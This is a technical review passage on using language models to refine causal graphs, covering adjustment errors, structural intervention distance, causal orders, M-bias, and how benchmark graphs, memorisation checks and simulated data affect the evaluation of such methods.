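Now a program asks a language model about "treatment" and "severity". The model may well answer that treatment changes severity, since that is what treatments are for. If the program turns the arrow to X → Z, severity looks like a mediator and treatment has no causes in the graph. The analyst adjusts for nothing, and the estimated effect is

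Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (Var(X) − 2 · Cov(X, Z)) / Var(X) = (2 − 2) / 2 = 0

The treatment appears useless, and the wrong graph seems to explain why. Each unit of treatment seems to raise recovery by 1 directly, but it also seems to raise severity by 0.5, which lowers recovery by 2 × 0.5 = 1. If severity lowered recovery by 4 per unit instead of 2, the estimate would be 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, and a helpful treatment would look harmful.

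The model's answer would be correct if the study had measured severity after treatment. A description such as "severity on admission" might prevent the mistake, and the dates in the patients' records would show whether severity was measured before or after treatment, without the need for a model.

No test of independence can reveal the error. Both graphs link all three pairs of variables, so they imply no independences at all and belong to the same equivalence class, with the same BIC. (With these exact numbers, treatment and recovery happen to be uncorrelated, and PC might delete the link between them. Changing the −2 to −1.5 removes the coincidence. The two graphs are still equivalent, and the wrong one gives an estimate of 0.25.)

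An extra assumption could let the data distinguish the true graph from the reversed one. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) note in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* that the data identify a linear graph with normal noise if all the noise variances are equal. In the true graph they are all 1, while the reversed graph needs variances of 2, 0.5 and 1. But whether the variances are equal depends on the units. If the hospital had recorded severity in numbers ten times as large, the variances in the true graph would no longer be equal.

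*CausalGuard* (2026) averages estimates from several graphs instead of relying on one. A language model proposes the graphs, independence tests remove some, and the program weights the estimates from the rest partly by BIC. This works best when the data can distinguish the candidates. The data can't distinguish the two graphs in the example, so if their weights started equal, they would stay equal, and the average would be 0.5.

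### Counting the effects that come out wrong

The reversed arrow spoils more than one estimate.

| Effect | True value | Estimate with the arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment on recovery | 1 | 0 |
| Treatment on severity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Severity on treatment | 1 | 0 |
| Severity on recovery | −1 | −2 |
| Recovery on treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery on severity | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, severity directly lowers recovery by 2 but also leads to more treatment, which raises recovery by 1. In the wrong graph, treatment looks like a confounder of severity and recovery, so the analyst adjusts for it and leaves the increase of 1 out of the estimated effect.

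The structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables with a wrong estimate, here 4 of 6. Peters and Bühlmann compute it from the two graphs alone. For each pair, the program takes the first variable's parents in the proposed graph and checks whether they form a valid adjustment set in the reference graph. If the second variable is one of those parents, the proposed graph implies that the first has no effect on the second, and the program checks whether that holds in the reference graph.

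A pair of variables counts as wrong if the estimated effect would be wrong for at least some data that the reference graph could generate. In practice, the estimate for such a pair is nearly always wrong. When Peters and Bühlmann generated 20,000 pairs of random graphs with random linear effects, SID equalled the number of wrong effects every time.

A single edge error (an SHD of 1) can produce an SID anywhere from 0 to 2(p − 1), where p is the number of variables. The treatment example reaches that maximum. In a five-variable example, reversing one arrow also reaches the maximum, with an SID of 8, while adding a false arrow to the same graph gives an SID of 0.

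The two measures can therefore rank algorithms differently. On simulated graphs with 40 variables and 100 samples, PC had the best SHD of the methods that Peters and Bühlmann compared. Its average SID was between 91 and 124, against 59 to 66 for GES and 119 for random graphs. The lower and upper bounds come from the best and worst ways of directing the edges that the algorithm left undirected. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) uses similar bounds to score graphs learned with a language model's help. If an algorithm left all three edges in the treatment example undirected, the bounds would be 0 and 6, the lowest and highest possible scores.

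SID does not measure the size of an error. If severity lowered recovery by only 0.02 per unit, the treatment effect estimated from the wrong graph would be 0.99 instead of 1, but the pair would still count as wrong.

### Extra, missing and reversed edges

The next table compares errors in the treatment graph, assuming the analyst adjusts for the treatment's parents. In the case with an extra arrow, the graph also includes the doctor on duty, who affects recovery only through how much treatment a patient gets.

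| Error | Variables adjusted for | Estimated effect of treatment (true value 1) | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra: doctor → recovery | severity, doctor | 1 | 0 |
| Missing: severity → recovery | severity | 1 | 1 |
| Missing: severity → treatment | none | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed: severity → treatment | none | 0 | 4 |

Peters and Bühlmann proved that SID is zero exactly when the proposed DAG contains every true arrow, however many false ones it adds. The adjustment set then includes all the true parents of the treatment, and none of the extra parents can be an effect of the treatment, because that would create a cycle. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which no variable affects any other but the proposed graph links every pair. With 20 variables, that graph has 190 false arrows and an SID of zero.

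The guarantee holds only if every true arrow is present and points the right way. Language models' most common mistake is adding arrows, but the models that Kumar and colleagues tested also missed many true ones.

An extra arrow can also make an estimate less precise. With the true graph, an analyst who wants the most precise estimate would adjust for severity and leave the doctor out. The false arrow makes the doctor look like a confounder, so the analyst adjusts for the doctor too. The estimate is still right on average, but if the doctor accounts for half of the variation in treatment among equally ill patients, its variance doubles, as if the study had half as many patients.

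A wrong edge can do more damage when a hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome. Researchers can then sometimes bound the effect with an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment. An instrument is useful because the graph has no arrow from it directly to the outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two instruments. With the true graph, the outer bounds on the effect were 0.01 and 0.41, so the effect had to be positive. A false arrow from one instrument to the outcome widened them to −0.23 and 0.59. The wider range still contained the correct one, but it included zero, so researchers could no longer tell whether the treatment helped or harmed.

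The error caused by a missing arrow depends on how the analyst chooses the adjustment set. If severity → recovery is missing, severity is still a parent of treatment, so adjusting for the treatment's parents gives an estimate of 1. An analyst who prefers the smallest valid set would see no need to adjust and would get 0. That preference is common and reasonable because, as Henckel and colleagues explain, adjusting for the treatment's parents is close to the least precise of the valid choices.

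Two experiments support this ranking of errors. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a causal graph to work out how much each variable contributes to a prediction. When the researchers corrupted 25, 50 or 75 percent of the edges, removing or reversing edges made the results much worse, while adding false ones had little effect. *Use What You Know* (2026) tests a neural network that estimates effects from data and whatever part of the graph the user supplies. Its estimates got worse quickly when it was given wrong directions, but only gradually when the same edges were withheld, which is a good reason to leave a doubtful edge undirected.

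For Win95pts, GES's graph had more wrong edges than CauTion's but contained more of the true arrows, and it gave fewer wrong effects. The ranking also helps explain this result.

### An order instead of a graph

Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, propose asking language models for a causal order instead of a full graph. A causal order is a list in which every cause comes before its effects, such as severity, treatment, recovery. If there are no hidden confounders, the variables before the treatment in a correct order form a valid adjustment set, because they include all of the treatment's parents and none of its effects.

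Variables can be put in causal order without telling direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose an expert who knows the smoking graph perfectly (smoking → bronchitis → cough ← pollen, with cough → medicine) says, for each pair of variables, whether one causes the other. The expert correctly says yes for the four direct causes and also for the four indirect ones (smoking and cough, smoking and medicine, bronchitis and medicine, and pollen and medicine). A program that turns each yes into an arrow draws eight arrows instead of four, for an SHD of 4. The order is still correct, and so is every effect estimated from it.

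Vashishtha and colleagues score an order by counting the true arrows that point backwards in it. Using the Asia network, they compared how well this count and SHD predict errors in estimated effects. With no backward arrows, the effect error stayed at 0.00 while SHD rose from 0 to 10. With SHD fixed at 3, the error rose from 0.14 to 0.57 as the count rose from one to three.

SID can be misleading here too. Henckel and colleagues consider a true graph in which every variable affects all later ones, and a proposed graph that is a chain in the same order. With ten variables, SID counts 64 of the 90 effects as wrong because the chain omits most parents. However, adjusting for all of a variable's ancestors in the chain gives every effect correctly. Henckel and colleagues therefore define a second distance, based on ancestors, which is zero for this chain.

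The treatment example is just as hard with an order or an ancestor-based distance. If a model puts treatment before severity, its order implies that there is nothing to adjust for, and the estimate is again 0.

### Asking about three variables at a time

Even an order is hard to get from separate questions about pairs, because the answers often form loops, and a graph with a loop has no order. Vashishtha and colleagues ask about triplets instead:

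1. For every set of three variables, the model gets their names, descriptions and the subject of the graph, and returns a small graph without loops.
2. Each pair appears in many triplets, and the program takes a majority vote among an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow. With 20 variables, there are 1,140 triplets and 18 votes per pair.
3. GPT-4 breaks ties.
4. If the combined graph still has loops, the program removes edges on which the votes were most divided, then reads off the order.

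In principle, the third variable gives useful context. A model given bronchitis along with smoking and cough may infer that smoking causes cough through bronchitis. Vashishtha and colleagues also argue that banning loops within a triplet lowers the error rate by itself, but their proof undercounts the cases in which the ban has no effect. The ban can also exclude the right answer. If the model has wrongly answered A → C and C → B, it can no longer give the correct answer B → A. With the count corrected, and under the proof's other assumptions, a model that gets 10 percent of single pairs wrong gets about 10.6 percent wrong with the ban, so any benefit must come from the context and the voting.

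Asking about triplets instead of pairs greatly reduced the number of loops. On Child, a 20-variable network, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers about pairs produced more than 3,000 loops, while its answers about triplets produced 391. After the program removed those 391 loops, only one true arrow pointed backwards, but 10 of the 20 variables had no links and so no place in the order. The remaining graph had an SHD of 28, worse than the 25 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

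Small models did not clearly beat a random order on Child. A random order would have about 12 or 13 of the graph's 25 arrows backwards, while Phi-3's had 17 and Llama 3 8B's had 12. Vashishtha and colleagues report that both models with triplets beat GPT-4 with pairs, but on Child this is true only in the sense that GPT-4's answers formed too many loops to give any order.

The researchers also used the orders to direct PC's undirected edges and as a soft prior for CaMML. They then estimated one effect per network. The table shows the error in each estimate.

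| Network | PC | PC with order | CaMML | CaMML with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cancer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Survey | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Asia | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Child | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

CaMML improved every time, though it had little error to remove. PC improved clearly only on Asia and got worse on Cancer. The sample is small, with one effect per network, and the models may have memorised these public networks.

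### When a confounder is missing from the data

A correct order guarantees a valid adjustment set only if the study recorded every confounder. If the hospital never recorded severity, the order "treatment, recovery" is correct, but the estimated effect is still 0. *Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) compares how different mistakes in linear graphs that allow for hidden confounders affect a method's precision, which is the share of effects it declares estimable that really are. Overlooking 10 percent of the hidden confounders lowered precision from 100 to 96.5 percent, while missing or extra arrows never lowered it below 98.9 percent.

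Hidden causes can also make it a mistake to adjust for a variable that comes before treatment. Suppose wealthier patients get more treatment and visit doctors more often, while frail patients visit doctors more often and recover more slowly. The study records past visits but not wealth or frailty. Visits are a collider, so adjusting for them makes wealth and frailty dependent and creates a false link between treatment and recovery. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the graph.

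Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, show that M-bias is usually small. If the four arrows have standardised strengths a, b, c and d, with a and b on the treatment side, the bias in a linear model is

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

With all four strengths at 0.3, this bias is about −0.008. Not adjusting for an ordinary confounder whose two arrows also have strength 0.3 gives a bias of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, about 11 times as large. If the two hidden causes are correlated, adjusting for the collider often reduces the total bias. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is generally better, although M-bias can be severe when the arrows are very strong.

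A more serious problem is bias amplification, which Cinelli and colleagues also list among the bad reasons to adjust. Return to the treatment example with severity unrecorded, and add a recorded variable, clinic policy, which has variance 1 and affects only how much treatment patients get:

X = Z + policy + noise

Without adjustment, the estimated effect is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Policy comes before treatment in the correct order, so the rule is to adjust for it. But adjusting removes variation in treatment that is unrelated to severity, so severity accounts for half of the remaining variation instead of a third. The estimate falls to 1 − 2/2 = 0, which is further from the true value than if the analyst had ignored the order.

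## How are refined graphs tested against known graphs, and can the tests be trusted?

To find out how good a refinement method is, researchers usually try it on a problem whose answer they already know:

1. They take a published network. This is a causal graph with a table for each variable, which gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.
2. They simulate data from it. A program draws a value for each variable that has no parents, then follows the arrows and draws the others from their tables. One pass gives one imaginary patient.
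3. They run a discovery algorithm on the data and refine its graph with a language model.
4. They compare the result with the published graph and calculate its F1 or structural Hamming distance (SHD).

Many of the networks come from bnlearn, an online collection. Its Asia network, about diagnosing lung disease, has 8 variables and 8 arrows. Its Alarm network, about monitoring patients, has 37 variables and 46 arrows. Kitson and Constantinou took their 26 networks from bnlearn and two similar collections. CauTion's published scores also come from this kind of test.

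Testing against known graphs is older than language models. It suits the algorithms PC and GES because they infer a graph from numerical data alone. A language model's training data may include the paper that published the graph, in which case its score is a poor guide to how well it will do on a new subject.

### Where the reference graphs come from

Tests of refinement need graphs about real subjects, and experts drew most of those. A randomly generated graph leaves no doubt about the right answer, but its variables have no meaning, so a language model can't help refine it.

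The most trustworthy reference graphs describe systems that people built. KaPatel and colleagues used a graph of a chemical plant that earlier researchers had derived from a description of the plant, and some of their graphs of computer systems follow from how the systems are connected. By contrast, one expert made their weather-station graph.

Experiments can also support a reference graph. The arrows in the Sachs graph show how 11 molecules in human immune cells affect one another, and biologists can test such arrows by activating or blocking one molecule and measuring the others. But studies don't all use the same version of the graph. Kitson and Constantinou use one with 17 arrows, while Takayama and colleagues appear to use one with 19, so the same arrow can be counted as right in one study and wrong in another.

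When several experts draw a graph, the result depends on how their answers are combined. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of Alzheimer's disease as a test. Five experts disagreed substantially about this graph, and the final version keeps every arrow that at least two of them accepted, so an arrow can count as true even though three experts left it out.

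This rule includes more true arrows than a majority vote would, but also more false ones. Suppose each expert independently draws each true arrow 60 percent of the time and each false one 10 percent of the time.

| Rule | True arrows kept | False arrows kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 experts | 91% | 8% |
| At least 3 of 5 experts | 68% | 0.9% |

The Alzheimer's graph has 11 variables, so 110 arrows are possible. If 90 of them are false, the lenient rule lets in about seven of these and a majority vote about one. Seven false arrows would matter a great deal, because the real graph has only 19 arrows.

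Some arrows in reference graphs don't describe causes. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* excluded a network about criminal psychology from its language-model tests because many of its arrows, such as violence → age, are useful for diagnosis but not causal. The paper also notes that the Alarm network has no causal path between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen). A model could reasonably predict one, since a kinked tube reduces ventilation.

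Mistakes like these lower the language model's score but not the algorithm's. If the reference graph contains violence → age, the simulated data will behave as though violence affected age. An algorithm that recovers the arrow from this data gets credit for it, while a language model is penalized for correctly rejecting it.

### Has the model seen the answer?

Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4's memory of six bnlearn networks in three ways:

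- **M1** gives the network's name and some of its variables, and the model has to name the rest.
- **M2** gives the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and the model has to list the remaining arrows.
- **M3** gives the name and part of the graph, and the model has to supply the missing variables and arrows.

The prompts included from 0 to 75 percent of the graph. The table shows F1 scores for the 0 percent case, where the M1 and M3 prompts contain only the network's name.

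| Network | M1, variables | M2, arrows | M3, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 reproduced every arrow in the Asia network when given the list of its variables. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had memorised several of these networks, which makes them unsuitable for testing causal reasoning.

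The M2 scores alone do not prove this, because a model can also work out arrows from the variable names. In Cancer, pollution and smoking cause lung cancer, which causes an abnormal X-ray and breathlessness, and anyone with some medical knowledge could draw those four arrows. Asia is a stronger case because it includes a bookkeeping variable called "either", which is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Few people would think to route the arrows through it.

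M3 gives the clearest evidence of memorisation, because GPT-4 reproduced the "earthquake" graph perfectly from its name, and nobody could deduce a whole graph from that word. In this network, John and Mary may telephone when a burglar alarm goes off. Yet GPT-4 had replied to Zečević and colleagues that it had no information about John or Mary. So a model may have memorised a graph and still not use it when a prompt contains only two variables.

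Single scores in these tests are unreliable. On the Child network, GPT-4 named every variable when the prompt gave only the network's name, but its F1 fell to 0.11 when the prompt already listed a quarter of the variables. On Alarm, GPT-4's M2 score fell from 0.49 to 0.00 as the prompt revealed more arrows. Adding information to a prompt shouldn't remove what the model has memorized, so the scores must also depend on how the model interpreted each prompt.

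### Four newer graphs

To avoid memorised answers, Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs published after the training data of their version of GPT-4 ended in 2021. One is the Alzheimer's graph, two are about COVID-19, which groups of 7 to 12 experts helped to build, and one is about bus delays in Sweden.

When the memory tests were repeated on these graphs, most scores were close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models had not seen the graphs before. On M2, GPT-4 scored 0.00 on all four graphs, however many arrows the prompt revealed, yet with a different prompt it found about 9 of the 19 arrows in the Alzheimer's graph. Even a model that had never seen the graph should have guessed a few arrows from the variable names. The zeros may mean that GPT-4 declined to answer, or that the program could not match its output to the variables.

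The different prompt came from LLM-BFS, a method that uses only the language model. It prompts the model for the variables that have no causes, then for the variables that each one affects, working down the graph. LLM-BFS had scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, but on the Alzheimer's graph it scored about 0.55, only slightly better than PC's 0.51.

Memorisation is one possible reason for the fall, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. It has more arrows per variable than Asia, some of its variables are measurements from brain scans, and the experts disagreed about it. A cleaner comparison would use the same graph with models trained before and after its publication. Srivastava and colleagues came close to this by also testing GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, whose training data could have included the graphs. GPT-4 Turbo did better than the older GPT-4 on the Alzheimer's graph but slightly worse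 on the smaller COVID graph. Models probably don't memorise a graph that appears in only one or two papers.

Testing on newer graphs prevents GPT-4 from copying a finished graph, but those graphs can still contain older facts that may have been in its training data. For example, the training data may well have included the fact that brains shrink with age, which is the kind of knowledge refinement methods are meant to use.

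### Does combining the model with PC still help?

Srivastava and colleagues also used these graphs to test a simple hybrid of LLM-BFS and PC. It makes every link in the LLM-BFS graph a hard constraint, so PC can't delete the link even when a test finds independence. These links keep the directions the language model gave them, and PC's usual rules then orient the others. The table shows F1 on simulated nonlinear data. In these columns PC uses Fisher's z-test, a standard test of partial correlation.

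| Graph | Variables | Arrows | PC | GPT-4 alone (LLM-BFS) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish buses | 11 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On the respiratory graph, the scores imply that the hybrid got 16 arrows right, more than PC alone (1) and GPT-4 alone (9) combined. PC had probably found several real links but not their directions, which GPT-4's arrows then supplied. The hybrid also produced about nine false arrows, compared with one for GPT-4 alone.

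No method worked on the 63-variable graph. The hybrid found about 10 of the 138 arrows and added roughly 150 false ones, so a graph with no arrows would have been closer to the reference. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-4 lost context as it worked deeper into the graph.

The gains on the smaller graphs also depend on which independence test PC used. With a kernel test, which can detect nonlinear relations, the hybrid scored 0.60, 0.73 and 0.50 on the three graphs. The first score only equals GPT-4's own, and the last is below that of PC alone with Fisher's test. Srivastava and colleagues stress that at least one version of the hybrid always came first, but a user with a new dataset would not know which one to choose. When the researchers simulated linear data instead, the Fisher version scored 0.56 on the respiratory graph, less than GPT-4 alone.

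The bus results are the hardest to interpret. The true graph is unknown, so the experts listed only ten arrows that must exist and ten that can't. Some methods' precision is so low that the scoring must have counted arrows on neither list as errors. The hybrid's score is also inconsistent with how the method is supposed to work. PC had to keep every link in GPT-4's graph, which had about 16 arrows, but the hybrid's precision and recall imply a graph with only 11.

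### Forbidding the edges the model left out

If the links a language model proposes help, the pairs it leaves unlinked might help too. Srivastava and colleagues tried forbidding links as well as requiring them. On the bus data, forbidding the arrows that experts had listed as impossible raised the F1 from 0.67 to 0.70. On the other two small graphs, they picked pairs at random from those GPT-4 had not linked. Forbidding 75 percent of these pairs lowered the F1 from 0.63 to 0.56 on the respiratory graph and from 0.62 to 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph.

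Forbidding the links that GPT-4 left out does harm because some of them may be true. The Alzheimer's graph has 55 pairs of variables, and GPT-4 linked about 13 of them. It found only 9 of the 19 true arrows, so up to 10 of the remaining 42 pairs, or nearly one in four, may really be linked.

In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues tested each of the hybrid's edges against the data and removed some of them. Removing a quarter lowered the F1 on the respiratory graph from 0.71 to 0.52, and they conclude that it is better to keep all the edges. But according to their description, the program removed the edges with the lowest p-values. In a test of independence, a low p-value is evidence that an edge is real, so the program would have deleted the best-supported edges first. The result doesn't show that removing the weakest edges would make the graph worse.

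### Other tests of memory

A larger benchmark, *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025), contains 35 causal graphs, 14 from public repositories and 21 from papers, and screens them for memorisation. Many of the graphs from papers exist only as pictures, so a model is less likely to have learned them. In the screening, a model first gets only the source of a graph and has to list its variables. If the number it lists is within 15 percent of the true number and the list covers more than 85 percent of the real variables, the model then has to list the arrows.

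GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both reproduced the Cancer graph perfectly and the Asia graph fairly well. GPT-4o named 95 percent of the variables in the Alarm graph but got many of its arrows wrong. When the two models later drew the graphs from descriptions, they made only about one error on Cancer and Asia combined. On other graphs with up to ten variables, GPT-4o made 0.80 errors per true arrow and Llama made 0.99. Memorisation probably explains part of why the models did better on Cancer and Asia, but those two graphs are also easy.

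Methods should also be compared on the same graphs. On graphs with up to ten variables, GPT-4o made 0.65 errors per true arrow when asked for the whole graph in one prompt, 1.67 when asked about pairs of variables in separate prompts, and 2.02 when asked about triplets. Vashishtha and colleagues had reported good results with triplets, but they used different graphs and mainly scored the causal order. Across all 35 graphs, the single prompt averaged 1.0 errors per true arrow, which is what a graph with no arrows would score.

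Kumar and colleagues applied the same screening to their 12 models and six graphs. It flagged 5 of the 72 combinations, all on AsiaM, which is Asia without the "either" variable. The flagged models' F1 on the arrows ranged from 0.50 for Phi-4 to 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose graph was one edit away from the reference. Four of the five larger models were flagged, so memorisation may explain some of the larger models' advantage on this graph. It can't explain why the larger models tended to draw too many arrows, because they also did so on the other five graphs, where no model was flagged.

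A model can fail the screening much more easily on a small graph. With seven variables, it needs to name only six to reach the second stage, while on Munin1 it would need to name 159 of 186. The screening can also miss a graph that the model knows. In the M3 test, GPT-4 produced none of Asia's arrows from the network's name, but in M2 it produced all of them when given the variables.

In January 2026, *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging* reported a simpler check, in which OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano was asked to write out five networks from memory. The model reproduced Asia almost perfectly, omitting only the node "either". It got 2 of 15 arrows right for a football network and none for a property-investment network, and it returned an empty list for Alarm. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reproduced much more of Alarm, so researchers need to repeat such checks for every model they use.

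Memorising a graph may not help a model answer questions about individual pairs of variables. For the pairs from Asia queried in the averaging method, gpt-5-nano was right only 68 percent of the time about whether a direct or indirect causal link existed.

KaPatel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells causal-analysis software, tested whether GPT-5.2 had memorized their benchmark papers. It could not complete distinctive sentences from the papers or identify which paper had used a given set of variables. But a model can learn a paper's graph without being able to reproduce its wording, so these checks do little to rule out that GPT-5.2 had already learned the graphs.

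### Giving the variables new names

Researchers can also try to make the graph unrecognisable to the model. KaPatel and colleagues replaced the variable names in their weather and computer-monitoring datasets with labels such as X1, rewrote the descriptions and removed the dataset names from the first prompt. On the weather data, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79. On the computer data, it fell noticeably only for the two versions of a messaging system, from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49. The model may have relied on memory in those two cases, or the new descriptions may have lost useful technical terms. Babakov and colleagues warn about the second possibility, because distorted descriptions make the test unfair.

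Kitson and Constantinou also renamed the variables in their networks to make the networks harder to recognize. In the Asia network, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". But the model that wrote the new names had seen the reference graphs, so the names could contain clues to some of the arrows even if the network was no longer recognizable.

After a reviewer raised this concern, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each set of prompts from 0 to 10, once for how recognisable the network was and once for how much causal structure the wording revealed. The disguise worked for some obscure networks. For example, when the prompt contained only variable names, the rating for a network about crop mildew fell from 7 to 2. The disguise did little to hide famous networks. Alarm, Child and Sachs each still scored 9, and Claude identified Alarm partly because it had 37 variables. For some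 well-known networks, Claude could match the new names to the old ones.

The ratings for revealed structure were mostly moderate, between 4 and 7. One shipping network included variables named "unstable_cargo_loading" and "stability_loss", which makes the arrow between them obvious. Of the 25 networks with published ratings, the new names revealed more structure than the originals in six and less in two. These ratings are one model's judgments, so small differences mean little.

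Kitson and Constantinou found almost no correlation between either rating and the improvement from combining the language models with the data. They take this as evidence that neither memorisation nor leakage explains their results. But improvement is the wrong measure to compare, because a model that had memorised a whole graph would give a nearly perfect answer by itself, and adding the data could hardly improve it.

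The language models' own F1 is a better comparison. Across the 26 networks, it has a rank correlation of about −0.2 with recognisability, so the models did slightly worse, if anything, on the networks that were easier to recognise. This supports Kitson and Constantinou's conclusion, although several famous networks are also large, which could hide some benefit from memory. The three models that answered the questions were also smaller than the auditor and may have recognised fewer networks.

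### Answers that leak through the prompt

A variable's description can reveal an arrow even if the model has never seen the graph. For CausalGraphBench, GPT-4o wrote the variable descriptions after reading the papers that presented the graphs. If a paper says that pollution was included as a cause of cancer, the description of pollution may hint at this. Kumar and colleagues took their six graphs from this benchmark, so their prompts could contain the same kind of hints.

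Sometimes the researchers write the hints themselves. For Alarm, *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging* added a note to its questions about direction that system failures are root causes, and that measurements depend on the patient's condition and cannot cause it. Both statements are sensible, and a real user who understood the equipment could add them. But they settle the direction of many arrows at once, so whoever wrote them deserves part of the credit for the result. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with carefully edited background text.

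A fair description of a variable covers what it measures, when and in what units. It should come from the dataset's documentation or from someone who hasn't seen the reference graph. Words such as "outcome" or "baseline" will still reveal something about the causal order, but a real user's data would contain the same clues.

### Data that are too clean

Simulated data usually have no missing values, measurement errors or hidden causes. They also contain every variable in the graph. The larger COVID graph includes bodily states that doctors can't observe directly, but the simulation gives the algorithm a number for each of them.

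*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging* shows how much this can matter. It tested algorithms on clean data and on noisy versions of the same networks with some variables hidden. The table shows the results for a version of PC on Alarm. The scoring counts a link with the wrong direction or no direction as half right, so precision mainly reflects whether the links are real.

| Samples | Precision, clean | Precision, noisy | F1, clean | F1, noisy |
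|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

On clean data, every link PC drew was real, and more data helped it find the rest. On noisy data, the share of PC's links that were false rose as the sample grew, because a large sample makes even a spurious dependence statistically significant.

Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge that the algorithms probably perform better on their clean data than they would in practice. Noise in the data doesn't affect a language model that works from variable names alone, so its knowledge might help more with real data than it did in these tests. But methods that check the model's proposals against the data would accept more false edges if the data were noisy.

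Simulated data can also contain clues to causal direction that real data lack. In Srivastava and colleagues' linear data, the noise in every variable has a variance of 1. Peters and Bühlmann describe this special case, in which every direction can be inferred from the data unless someone changes a variable's units. PC can't use this clue because it relies on correlations, which don't depend on the variables' scale, but some other algorithms can.

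### Settings chosen with the answers in view

Researchers can also tune a method's settings to the graphs used to test it. The clearest example is the second version of ALCM, which weights algorithms by their accuracy against the true graph. Milder examples are reporting whichever of two independence tests did better on each graph and writing extra instructions for one network.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging* avoided this for its numerical settings. It generated 15 random graphs with 5 to 50 variables, chose the settings that worked best on them, and kept those settings for all the published networks. LLM-CR's weights also came from a separate graph, but a single graph is a narrow basis for choosing them.

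### What a sound test would include

The reference graph should be newer than the language model's training data, and its creators should publish each expert's graph as well as the final one. Researchers could then score each expert's graph against one built from the other experts' answers. If experts reach an F1 of only 0.6, a model that scores 0.55 is doing well. Arrows the experts never judged should not count as errors.

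Before the test, testers should check whether the model has memorized the graph by asking it to reproduce the graph twice, once from the source's title and once from the list of variables. If the model reproduces oddities, such as the correct position of the variable "either" or the Child network's strange arrow from disease to age, the graph was probably in its training data. A link from smoking to cancer is weaker evidence, because it could come from general medical knowledge.

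Real measurements are the best data for these tests. If researchers have to simulate data, they should include noise and hide some variables, and they should check that changing the units doesn't change the results. They should choose all settings and prompts using graphs that aren't in the test. They should also score the algorithm alone, the language model alone and a graph with no arrows, all by the same rules. If the graph is meant for estimating effects, they should report the structural intervention distance as well.

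Testing on one graph is not enough, because a few arrows can change the F1 of an 11-variable graph by 0.1 or more. The graphs also go out of date. The four that Srivastava and colleagues used were new to a model whose training data ended in 2021, but all four were probably available when the models of late 2026 were trained. Srivastava and colleagues recommend building new benchmarks from each year's papers.

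## How can a refined graph be checked when the true graph is unknown?

Scores on published graphs show how well a method does on average. A hospital that has refined a graph of its own patients needs to know whether that graph is right, but it has no reference graph to compare it with.

The hospital can compare the graph with its data, but independence tests can't check the direction of arrows that PC leaves undirected, such as smoking → bronchitis. These are the arrows for which a language model is most useful. To check them, the hospital needs other information, such as an experiment, an unusual event or an expert's knowledge.

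### Testing the independences a graph implies

The chain A → B → C implies that A and C are independent given B. In a linear model with normal noise, the correlation between A and C must then equal the product of the other two correlations. If A and B correlate at 0.6, and B and C at 0.5, A and C should correlate at 0.30. Suppose the correlation in a sample of 500 is 0.45 instead. The partial correlation of A and C given B is

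(0.45 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.15 / 0.69 ≈ 0.22

This is almost five standard errors from zero, so something is wrong. The graph may lack an arrow between A and C, a hidden variable may affect both, or the study may have measured B badly. The test can't distinguish these explanations. If the correlation had been 0.30, the chain would have passed the test, but so would the reversed chain and the fork A ← B → C.

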